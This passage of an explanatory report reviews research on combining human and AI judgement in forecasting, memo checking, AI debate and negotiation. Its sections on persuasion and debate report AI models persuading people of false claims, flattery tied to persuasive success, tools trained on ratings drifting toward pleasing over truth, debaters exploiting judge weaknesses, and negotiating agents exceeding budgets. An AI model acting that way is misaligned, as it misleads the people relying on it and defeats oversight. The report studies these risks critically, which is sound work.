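The researchers then calculated the correlation between each ranking and the amounts the projects eventually raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. The best investor reached 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone. No combination of a person and a model beat the best model.

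The sample was only thirty projects, and the gap between the best model and the best investor was only marginally significant (p = 0.063). The managers' ranking is also a poor test of a crowd, because each comparison rests on little more than one person's judgement. The correlation may also not be what an investor cares about most. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's raised 50%. But a single project raised more than a third of all the money, so much of this difference may depend on who picked that project.

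Csaszar and colleagues combined rankings that the people and models had made separately, and they say that real collaboration might give different results. The summaries also left out anything an investor might learn by phoning the founders.

### Three ways of using a model

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study of teams of three recruited in Berkeley, California. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen could use one of four language models. Each team discussed ten live Polymarket questions from a pool of 30, and each member then gave a forecast.

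Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer. "Validators" made a guess and used the model to check it. "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with the model. The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better).

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
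| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models. This result and that of the Kickstarter tournament are roughly what we would expect from Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews for a task at which the AI is better than people. The Cyborgs are the exception, and the pilot's most interesting claim is that people like them can improve on a model that is better than most people.

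That claim is based on nine people. Ming classified them after the fact, and the paper doesn't report whether the classification was blind to their scores. People also chose how to use the model, so the Cyborgs may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored higher on tests of reasoning and much higher on questionnaires about curiosity and intellectual humility. The gap in humility was about four standard deviations, far larger than psychologists usually find between groups. Team members also discussed the questions with each other, so their scores are not independent.

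Some of the labels and conclusions don't fit the numbers well. Always copying the weakest of the four models would have produced a score of about 0.071, so the Automators, who scored 0.104, can't have copied very faithfully. Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or beat the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's. The pilot also didn't fix the time between people's forecasts and the recording of the market price, which makes even a close comparison unreliable.

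Ming calls the findings preliminary and is planning a larger trial. The Validators' result is a particularly good reason to run one. They had access to models that did far better, but they scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always forecasting 0.5.

### When a person's forecast is worth adding

A person can improve an AI's forecast even if she is less accurate than the AI, provided that she makes different mistakes. Suppose that neither forecaster is biased, so that their errors average out to zero. Let a be the typical size of the AI's error, h the typical size of the person's error, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If a combined forecast gives the person a weight of w and the AI the rest, its average squared error is

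w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)ρah

With no weight on the person, this is a², the AI's own squared error. If w is very small, the terms in w² hardly matter, and the formula is approximately a² − 2wa(a − ρh). A little weight on the person therefore reduces the error if a is greater than ρh, or in other words if

ρ < a/h

If the person's errors are 1.5 times as large as the AI's, the person's forecast should get positive weight in a weighted average of the two only if the correlation between their errors is below 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The best weight for the person's forecast is a(a − ρh)/(a² + h² − 2ρah), where a and h are the typical sizes of the AI's and the person's errors and ρ is the correlation between those errors.

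A simple average helps under much narrower conditions, because it gives the person half the weight however inaccurate she is. Its squared error is (a² + h² + 2ρah)/4. When h is 1.5 times a, this is less than the AI's own squared error, a², only if ρ is below 0.25. The table shows the results when the AI is typically off by 0.10 and the person by 0.15.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error of a simple average |
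| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31% | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| 0.50 | 14% | 0.098 | 0.109 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 0.100 | 0.115 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the person's forecast can still improve the AI's, but only slightly and only if it is given a small weight. A simple average of the two would be less accurate than the AI's forecast alone.

The ministry can check the condition on past questions without knowing any true probabilities. For each question, it subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from the official's forecast and from the AI's, and multiplies the two differences. If the average of these products is lower than the AI's Brier score, giving the official a little weight would have improved the AI's forecasts. The test works even if the forecasts are biased, but it can easily give the wrong answer by chance when there are few questions.

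The same reasoning helps to explain the Kickstarter result. Csaszar and colleagues gave the investor's and the model's rankings equal weight. If the two rankings behave like ordinary measurements, the combined ranking's correlation of 0.67 with the outcome implies that they correlated with each other at about 0.58, the top of the range the paper reports for investors and leading models. With that much overlap, even the best weights would have left the combined correlation at about 0.74, because the investor's ranking contained almost no information about the outcome that the model's lacked.

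Top forecasters are more likely to gain from averaging their forecasts with an AI's. In Wilson's report on the summer 2026 contest, the professionals and the bot team nearly tied. If their errors are about the same size, a/h is close to 1, and even a simple average should help unless they make almost identical mistakes. Similarly, combining the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, although the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market. Xu et al. note that a weak forecaster with independent errors can add more than a strong one who repeats what the others already know.

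An official who reads the same news as the AI will probably make many of the same mistakes. She has more to add if she has just learned from the laboratory that its tests are two weeks behind. But as AI forecasters improve, a falls and the condition becomes harder to meet. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to chess. By their account, people could still make the difference in human–computer teams from about 1994 to 2004, after which the computers were much stronger.

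### Overreliance and underreliance

The formula assumes a fixed weight, but people decide case by case how much to trust an AI. They can do better than any fixed weight if they know when the AI is likely to be wrong. If they don't, they may treat its suggestion as a strong guide without looking for more information (overreliance), or ignore good suggestions, for example because they dislike automation (underreliance).

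Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment contains evidence of overreliance. They randomly assigned participants to a good or a bad adviser, which were the same model with different instructions. On the question about migrants, the bad adviser's users made errors twice as large as the good adviser's users (0.68 against 0.34). Many of the bad adviser's users evidently accepted numbers they could have questioned.

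People underrelied on the AI when judging the hotel reviews. They got 69% right, compared with the AI's 73%, and could only have done worse than the AI by overruling it when it was correct. For every 100 reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Ming's Validators may be a more extreme case, and people also override good advice in bargaining.

To learn which mistake people are making when the joint score is poor, the ministry has to record the AI's forecast next to the official's final one and check whether her changes improved it. Otherwise it might respond to a few bad overrides by telling staff to trust the AI more, which would make them less likely to catch its errors.

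### When everyone asks the same model

An AI can make every member of a group more accurate while making the group's average forecast less accurate. Suppose 100 officials forecast independently, each with a typical error of 0.20. Most of their errors cancel out, so their average forecast is typically off by only 0.02. They then all consult the same model, which has a typical error of 0.10, and each moves halfway towards its forecast. Each official's typical error falls to 0.11, but the average forecast's typical error rises to 0.05, because half of the model's error is now in every forecast and can't cancel out.

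Real groups have less to lose by consulting the same model, because people who read the same news already share many errors. If the officials' errors correlate at 0.3 before they consult the model, the typical error of their average is 0.11. Consulting the model reduces it to 0.07 if the model's errors are independent of theirs.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Fügener and colleagues, which found that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while making the crowd less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues checked whether AI advice made the crowd less accurate in their experiment by comparing the median forecast of each group. Over all six questions, the error of the median was no worse with either adviser than in the control group.

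When the Bitcoin question is excluded, people who used the bad adviser show the same pattern as the officials in the example. Individually, they had smaller errors than the control group (0.47 against 0.67), but their median forecast had a larger error (0.28 against 0.15). The good adviser reduced both kinds of error. A shared adviser is therefore most dangerous to a group when it has a consistent bias, because it moves everyone in the same wrong direction.

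Xu et al. report that discussion made groups of AI forecasters more accurate when the members were different models, but not when they were copies of the same model. They also describe an experiment in which giving each member different evidence prevented herding. A ministry could try having its staff use different models or read different sources before they meet.

### Designs that may help

The simplest safeguard is for the official to record her estimate before she sees the AI's. She then can't copy the AI's estimate, and the ministry can measure how accurate she is and how strongly her errors correlate with the AI's. If she writes down 0.20, the AI gives 0.30, and the ministry gives her estimate a weight of one seventh based on past questions, the combined forecast is 0.286.

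None of the experiments above compared people who recorded an estimate first with people who didn't, so the case for recording one is mostly theoretical. It could even backfire. Ming's Validators also started with their own guess, and they seem to have used the model to confirm it. An official may defend a number more stubbornly once she has written it down. It may be safer for someone else, or a fixed formula, to combine her forecast with the model's.

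More evidence supports dividing up the work. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review found that people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of the task. Researchers didn't randomly assign which studies divided the work, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. In the 2024 review, only three experiments had divided the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. For the outbreak question, the AI might calculate the base rate and collect case counts, while the official considers what could make this winter different. Ming's notes describe the Cyborgs working roughly this way.

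Field evidence suggests that the best way to divide forecasting between people and AI depends on the task. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a large experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human input improved long-range forecasts in stable conditions. They also describe a bakery study in which AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. Staff who only try to match the AI's forecast may neglect its purpose.

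Designers often add explanations or confidence levels to an AI's advice. In the 2024 review, neither made a significant difference. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, though this too is only a correlation. Perhaps this is because language models give more useful explanations.

A more drastic option is an AI that doesn't give answers. Ming gave another 30 people a model that responded to questions with prompts to think further. Nine of them worked like Cyborgs, compared with 9 of 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI and worse than the Automators' 0.104. Withholding the AI's forecast prevents people from copying it when it is bad, but they also lose the benefit when it is good. Participants disliked the model, rating it about 1 or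 2 out of 10.

Prediction markets are another way to combine people and AI. People can trade when they think the price is wrong and stay out when they have nothing to add. Chakravorti and colleagues had people trade alongside simple AI agents on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. They had trained the agents on 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets did at least as well as agent-only markets in four of the six fields, but worse in marketing and education. The agents had seen only five education studies in training, so human knowledge should have been especially useful there. But each field had only five findings, so one surprising result could have changed the outcome.

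## Tools that examine arguments, evidence and plans

Even with an accurate forecast of an outbreak, a health ministry still needs to check whether its plan for dealing with one makes sense. Suppose an official has written a four-page memo recommending that the ministry spend 10 million on vaccine now. She writes that the vaccine prevents 80% of infections and that regional hospitals can store it, and she quotes a well-known epidemiologist who calls an outbreak "almost certain". AI tools could simulate how the plan would work in different possible futures, trace the memo's claims to their sources, look up how often the epidemiologist has been right, or have two models argue for and against the purchase. The memo and everything the tools find in it are invented.

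Researchers have tested debate between models on hundreds of people, but the other tools exist mainly as prototypes and written designs. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks on pilot projects in this area. The organisers expected roadmaps and prototypes, and hoped that some would grow into new organisations.

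### Playing a plan forward

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a scenario tool that nobody has yet built in full. The user enters a situation and a plan, and the program requests missing details and identifies which people and organisations matter. Language models then simulate what each of these actors does next, while another model, the "game master", determines the results. The program runs the scenario hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred, what led to it, and where a small change would have made a large difference.

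Suppose the doses spoil in 40% of the stories that include an outbreak, because the hospitals' cold rooms are already full of flu vaccine. In an outbreak, the purchase would then avert an average loss of 60 million instead of 100 million, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of an outbreak were above about 17%, rather than 10%. Even if the 40% is wrong, the stories are useful if the official had never considered that storage might fail, because she can phone the hospitals to check.

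The 40% figure deserves little trust. It comes from the game master's guesses, and a thousand more runs would only show how consistently the model makes them. Forethought acknowledges that a bias in the game master would distort everything that follows, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. It suggests trying the method on historical situations and comparing the near-term parts of scenarios with expert forecasts. Even if carried out, these checks would leave some doubt about whether a coherent story reflects how events unfold.

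A reader with experience of scenario planning raised a different objection in a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*. The reader thought that much of the benefit comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, and that few people may read the report afterwards. A program that produces four finished options would lose that benefit, and would also leave out anything that only the people in the room know. A hospital manager, for example, might have mentioned that the cold rooms were full.

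### Tracing claims to their sources

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), an earlier set of designs, includes a tool that traces where claims come from. It splits a text into single claims and marks each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It then follows the citations back, rates the source at each step, and looks for conflicts of interest and for sources that cite each other in a circle. The reader gets a tree of sources for each claim.

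The tree traces the memo's 80% to a ministry briefing, then to the manufacturer's press release, and finally to a trial in which 80% of volunteers developed antibodies. The trial did not measure infections. Each document copied the figure from its source, so the documents do not independently confirm it.

Errors accumulate along such a chain. If the tool reads each of the three links correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole chain right 86% of the time. It would trace ten such claims without a mistake only about one time in five. The tool also checks only what the official wrote, so it wouldn't flag that she never mentions a cheaper option, such as reserving doses for 2 million without buying them.

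Cost is a minor problem for a memo about a purchase of 10 million. For a related tool that flags misleading rhetoric, Forethought assumes five model calls per sentence, each using 1,000 tokens (fragments of words). At the prices it uses, checking an 80-sentence memo would cost between about 13 cents and a few tens of dollars, though checking everything a person reads in a day would be too expensive.

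Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to a full tracing system, and early versions of the rhetoric checker exist. The closest tool in wide public use is probably Community Notes on the social network X, where readers add context to misleading posts. Bots began writing some of the notes in 2025. X shows a note widely only if many readers from across the political spectrum rate it helpful. These ratings are an imperfect test of accuracy, so X could widely show a false note that appeals to both sides or hold back an accurate one that offends one side.

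### Checking track records

A different tool could help assess the epidemiologist's warning by checking the epidemiologist's track record. In Forethought's design, a reliability tracker collects a person's past statements, dates them, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model compares the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person did. The tracker then rates the person's reliability for each kind of statement, perhaps broken down by topic. Early prototypes exist.

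Suppose the epidemiologist called an outbreak "almost certain" in each of eight winters, and outbreaks occurred in three. If "almost certain" means 95%, her Brier score is 0.565 (lower is better). Forecasting the base rate of 30% every year would have scored 0.24. Vague wording makes such scores debatable, and Forethought suggests averaging over plausible readings. Here the reading hardly matters, because even if she meant 80%, her score would be 0.415, still worse than the base-rate forecast.

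Commentators can get good records by luck. If 100 of them guess at random on three yes-or-no questions, about 12 or 13 will probably get all three right. People who know that someone is keeping score can also delete failed predictions or stick to safe ones, so Forethought would track deletions and give credit for interesting claims. A poor record doesn't make this winter's warning false, so the official should still ask the epidemiologist what evidence she has.

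### Debate before a human judge

In an AI debate, two models receive opposite answers to a question and argue for them over several rounds, and a person then decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For the memo, one model could argue for buying the vaccine now and the other for reserving doses. Bringing up the antibody trial and the full cold rooms would help the second model win. The official might still side with the more persuasive model, and if the best choice is a third option, mentioning it would help neither model win.

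*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text that they had little time to read. Debate worked better when only the debaters could see the text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used this arrangement with language models, and swapped the order of the two answers so that neither had an advantage. The debates helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made these judges more accurate. But a second 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, found that when the debaters had no hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting judges answer the question themselves.

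Later experiments looked at people who start with a mistaken belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not it was true. Their final judgements correlated more strongly with the truth after debates (0.41) than after conversations with the single adviser (0.20). Among people who held mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser disagreed with them.

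Part of that fall in accuracy comes from the study's design. These people were initially right 65.5% of the time, so an adviser that contradicted them was usually wrong, and persuading them would tend to make them less accurate. Still, an official who consults one fluent model, with no opponent to correct it, faces a realistic danger of being misled in the same way.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in all, on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the people to begin with a false general belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and advisers.

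| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then took part in a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate and from weighted voting were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carries over to related questions, but that gain could easily be due to chance (p = 1.0).

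The evidence that debate works better than a single adviser is weaker than it looks in the table. The debate group started ten points lower, which left more room to improve, and it finished only nine points higher. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point gap between groups that small could also be chance. With only two statements to choose from, guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is a weak basis for spending 10 million. A weighted vote looks more promising, and a ministry could easily have several officials read the same debate.

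### Models that persuade whether or not they are right

Debate matters more if a single model can persuade people of almost anything, and recent models are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed minds more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even when these experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and win £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

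Other studies also suggest that AI persuades people mainly by giving them information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting facts. Studies have found mixed results on whether tailoring messages to the individual makes them more persuasive.

The information that models use to persuade people is not always accurate. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models and instructions that persuaded best also produced less accurate claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested only one model, a newer one, and found that 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy threshold. But even a model that made only true statements could persuade the official to buy the vaccine by not mentioning the cold rooms.

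*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people notice bad advice. People answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers varied how often the AI argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations and measured whether it persuaded people in the fifth. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong.

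Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong all four times still persuaded people 48% of the time, and one with a perfect record persuaded them 38% of the time. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. People trusted the AI from the start rather than gradually, and only evidence of its mistakes reduced that trust. An official who uses an AI to check memos rarely gets such evidence, because most of its mistakes are never discovered.

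In the first of the four experiments, 123 psychology students answered puzzles that students in an earlier test got right only 47% of the time. Specialists might be harder to mislead about their own fields, but a memo that covers epidemiology, logistics and contract law will go beyond most officials' expertise.

### Comparing persuasion with truth

Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) proposes a measure called asymmetric persuasion to distinguish helpful from unhelpful persuasion. It compares how well an AI persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of any claim, true or false.

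Suppose one model convinces 70% of people when it argues for a true claim and 30% when it argues for a false one. A second model convinces 80% either way. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the first model convinces 50% of people overall and the second 80%. The first model's rate is 20 percentage points higher on true claims than overall, while the second's is the same on both.

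If half of all claims are true, a claim that the first model has convinced a listener of is 70% likely to be true (0.7/(0.7 + 0.3)). With the second model, the figure is still 50%, so a listener who doesn't know whether a claim is true learns nothing from being convinced of it. The second model would be the better teacher if someone made sure that it argued only for true claims.

When Finnveden wrote, one published test suggested that models were significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. But Jones and colleagues found that truth gave the AI an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their answers. Some false answers were also hard for the AI to defend coherently, and a more capable model might defend them better. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't show that the advantage has shrunk over time.

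### Flattery and the missing ground truth

Of the strategies that Jones and colleagues identified in the conversations, flattery was most strongly associated with success. The researchers did not instruct some models to flatter and others not to, so flattery may not have caused the success. People whose questionnaire answers showed that they enjoy thinking hard were the most resistant to persuasion. A tool for checking memos could come to flatter its users without anyone intending it, because they are often the people whose work it criticises.

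Developers often have no ground truth against which to check a tool's criticism of a memo, so they are likely to improve the tool by asking users how helpful they found the criticism. Forethought warns that training on such ratings could easily reward persuasiveness instead of truth. It calls the result "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without anyone noticing.

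A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a user's rating of a criticism is the sum of how informative it is and how pleasant it is to read, and that both vary in the usual bell-shaped way. Let their standard deviations be s and q, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If training raises the average rating by favouring highly rated criticisms, the share of the increase that comes from better information is

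(s² + ρsq)/(s² + q² + 2ρsq)

If pleasantness varies twice as much as informativeness and the two are unrelated, only 20% of the improvement in ratings comes from more informative criticism. If the most informative criticisms tend to be the least pleasant, with a correlation of −0.7, the share is about −18%, which means the tool becomes less informative as its ratings go up.

In the ministry, a criticism such as "your 80% refers to antibodies" means a week of rewriting for the official, while a suggestion to shorten the summary takes her ten minutes. If she rates the suggestion more highly, a later version of the tool may produce more like it. She would be more satisfied, and her ratings would not show that the criticism was missing.

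### How far the remedies have been tested

The remedy with the best experimental support is to tell people when the AI was wrong. A ministry can't do this for a new memo, but it could run the tool on, say, 20 old memos whose errors are now known, and count the errors it finds and the false alarms it raises. Some of those errors may have been reported in the news and so be in the model's training data, the same leakage that spoils backtests of AI forecasters.

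*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people were less persuaded when a chatbot warned them that it was trying to persuade them. But nearly all of that chatbot's claims were accurate, so the warning must often have made people resist accurate information, and it did not necessarily make their beliefs more accurate.

Developers can test tools for flattery. Forethought proposes public benchmarks in which a tool makes the same judgement twice, with a different answer pleasing the user each time. The official could run a similar test by submitting the memo once as her own work and once as a rival's. If the tool finds two faults when she says the memo is hers and nine when she says it is the rival's, its judgement depends on the memo's supposed author. This test can reveal bias, but a tool that misses the antibody error both times would still pass.

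*DeliberationBench* (2026), which came out of the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship, tests how language models influence people's views on policy questions that have no correct answer. It uses four large American polls from 2019 to 2023, in which people gave their opinions before and after discussing proposals together. A randomised experiment then measures whether language models shift people's views on the same 65 proposals in a similar direction. The standard for judging models is therefore a process that many people trust, rather than a set of correct answers. A model could score badly because it misleads people, or because it gives them a good argument that nobody raised in the discussions.

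Using one AI to judge another would be cheaper than asking people, but the tool could pick up the judge's weaknesses. When Carro and colleagues had language models judge debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. They also describe recent work on training models through debate. In one 2026 study, this training improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, where researchers can check the answers, but the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. In another, models trained through debate were less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly than models trained with a standard method.

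Forethought also recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, partly so that people don't get locked into trusting a poor one. It favors training methods for which there is some theoretical reason to expect progress towards the truth, but admits that it has no clear picture of a full solution.

Finnveden's most useful proposal is an experiment that nobody appears to have run at scale. One team would build an AI adviser to be as accurate as possible about events over the next year, and a second team would build one to mislead people as subtly as it could. Participants would make forecasts with one adviser or the other, and a year later the researchers would know who had been misled and by which kinds of argument. They could then apply those lessons to questions whose answers can't be checked later. Finnveden suggests starting soon because the experiment has to use future events. Researchers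 could test a model on past events if it were trained only on older text, but human participants would already know what happened.

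## How AI advisers, coaches and delegates change a negotiation

Once the health ministry has decided to buy vaccine, it must agree on terms with the manufacturer. An AI can help the ministry's negotiator as an adviser that proposes moves, a coach that comments on the moves she makes, or a delegate that bargains for her. In laboratory exercises, a leading language model has bargained about as well as trained business students, or better. There is much less evidence that people get better deals with an AI's help, and most of it comes from short games with invented payoffs.

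### The five tasks of a negotiator

A negotiator has to work out her own priorities, estimate the worst deal the other side would accept, put together packages of terms, choose which one to offer, and word the offer. A language model can help with every step, but ordinary code is better at the arithmetic.

**Priorities.** The official may say that fast delivery is "critical" and that paying on delivery "would help". A program can't use those words to score a deal, but a language model can question her until it has numbers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff, its model Claude bargained on behalf of 69 employees. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Claude first asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style their agent should negotiate.

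Questions about trade-offs are the most useful. Suppose the official tells the model that she would accept a delay of up to 20 days if the ministry could pay for the doses on delivery instead of in advance. The delivery dates under discussion are two months apart, so 20 days is a third of the range. If every day of delay matters equally, paying on delivery is worth a third as much as getting the earliest date instead of the latest, which matches the 20 and 60 points in the first section's example. Code can do this calculation and detect contradictions between her answers.

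**The other side's reservation value.** Clues about what the manufacturer could get elsewhere often come from remarks, such as a mention of an unsold batch. Language models can understand such remarks but don't always use them well. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models bargain over a house. In one version, the buyer's instructions gave a target of $225,000 and a limit of $235,000, and added that the buyer's family urgently needed a house and had no other leads. Without background information about the house, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini kept settling at about $225,000, however strong or weak the buyer's position was. People adapted more smoothly to the situation.

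Code can update an estimate using Bayes' rule. Suppose the ministry thinks the manufacturer's best alternative is equally likely to be worth 25 or 50 points, and the manufacturer refuses the halfway deal, which is worth 40 points to it. The manufacturer would certainly refuse if its alternative were worth 50, and might refuse 30% of the time if it were worth 25, in the hope of a better offer. The refusal therefore raises the probability that the alternative is worth 50 from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77%. The 30% is a guess, which a language model may help with.

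*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared custom-built Bayesian programs with 216 people and several language models. The Bayesian programs gained the most by making aggressive offers that other players often rejected. The people and the language models gained similar amounts.

**Packages of terms.** Eight issues with five options each give 390,625 possible packages. Code can score all of them almost instantly and discard those that are not Pareto-efficient. Some language models are very bad at this arithmetic. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2's calculations in simulated negotiations were always right, while those of the older GPT-4.1 were right 5.4% of the time. A language model is more useful for suggesting an issue that nobody has listed. It might propose that the manufacturer store the doses because the hospitals'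 cold rooms are full. Once the official has put a value on storage, code can include it in the packages.

**Choosing an offer.** Suppose the ministry has one offer left. It could propose early delivery in return for advance payment, which is worth 60 points to each side. The manufacturer would accept this whether its alternative is worth 25 or 50, and the ministry would gain 30 points over its own reservation value. The ministry could instead ask for early delivery with only half the money in advance, which is worth 70 points to the ministry and 30 to the manufacturer. This would gain the ministry 40 points if the manufacturer accepted and nothing if it refused, so it is better only if the chance of acceptance is above 75%. After the earlier refusal, that chance is 23%, so the first offer is better.

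Code can also enforce limits. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) found that some buyer agents in simulated haggling over electronics, vehicles and property exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets also conceded sooner and got smaller discounts, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. The ministry could give the language model only a target and keep the true limit in a separate program that blocks any deal beyond it. That would prevent overspending, though the agent might still concede too early.

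The language model has the clearest advantage over ordinary code in wording messages, where code can do little more than fill in a template. The model can explain the offer politely, answer objections and write in the manufacturer's language.

### What people did with an adviser, a coach and a delegate

The most direct comparison of the three kinds of help is an experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues. They recruited 324 people to play in groups of three, and analysed the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished. Each group played three bargaining games, with a different kind of help available in each, in random order.

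On each of the nine turns, one player proposed a swap of coloured chips, such as seven red for three green, and the other two privately decided whether to accept. Players could use the AI or act alone on any turn, and the others couldn't see which they chose. All three kinds of help used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simulations, groups made up only of this AI achieved 59.5% of the highest possible surplus, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier study.

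| Form of help | People who would choose it again | Proposals made with AI | Change in group's share of possible surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% preferred no help. People who chose the adviser often said they liked staying in control. Yet only the delegate came with a statistically significantly higher joint surplus (p = 0.033), and that gain was not significant after correcting for the comparison of three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The comparison is also with groups from the earlier study, who played under the same rules but were not part of the random assignment.

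Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". In the adviser games, accepted trades that people proposed with the AI's help produced an average joint surplus of 3.20, against 2.68 for trades they proposed alone. But people often didn't ask for a proposal, and they changed 29% of those they received, more often making the trade smaller than larger. With the coach, only about 30% of people revised their offer after reading its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach disagreed.

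People did dilute or ignore good proposals, but this explains only a small part of the delegate's advantage over the adviser. The adviser games had 158 AI-assisted trades with an average surplus of 3.20, and the delegate games had 160 averaging 3.29. The trades that people proposed without AI differed more, with 157 averaging 2.68 in the adviser games and 186 averaging 3.11 in the delegate games. These trades account for nearly nine tenths of the extra surplus in the delegate games.

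The researchers suggest that the delegates' proposals encouraged everyone else to make better ones. In the delegate games, people who never used the AI for a proposal earned 21.6% more than people in the earlier study, which would fit that explanation and offer some reassurance that delegates don't simply exploit people who have no help.

However, the 21.6% gain could be due to chance (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). It may also reflect who chose to play alone. Good bargainers may have been willing to accept an adviser's suggestions but unwilling to hand over a whole turn. Unassisted players in the adviser games gained nothing, although just as many AI-assisted trades took place around them. Zhu, Thain and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests self-selection.

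The set-up also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage. The AI took about 10 seconds to respond and players had 60 seconds per turn, so they had to read its suggestions in a hurry. The delegate avoided this problem because it acted without needing the player to read anything first.

A nine-turn game with fixed private values leaves out much of what makes the vaccine purchase difficult. The experimenters assigned the players' priorities, so the players didn't have to work them out. They also couldn't talk freely or add new issues, they played under pseudonyms, and they weren't accountable for bad trades. A player who makes an AI's bold offer more cautious loses surplus in this game, but the same caution could be sensible with a supplier the ministry will need again next winter.

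The experiment is better evidence about short, one-off exchanges whose gains everyone can easily count. Its main lesson for the ministry is that a good adviser is of little use if the official rewrites or ignores its proposals. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate's offer goes out after a short delay unless the user vetoes it. They haven't tested this, and point out that a user who feels she must check every offer would lose much of the benefit.

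### Warmth and dominance

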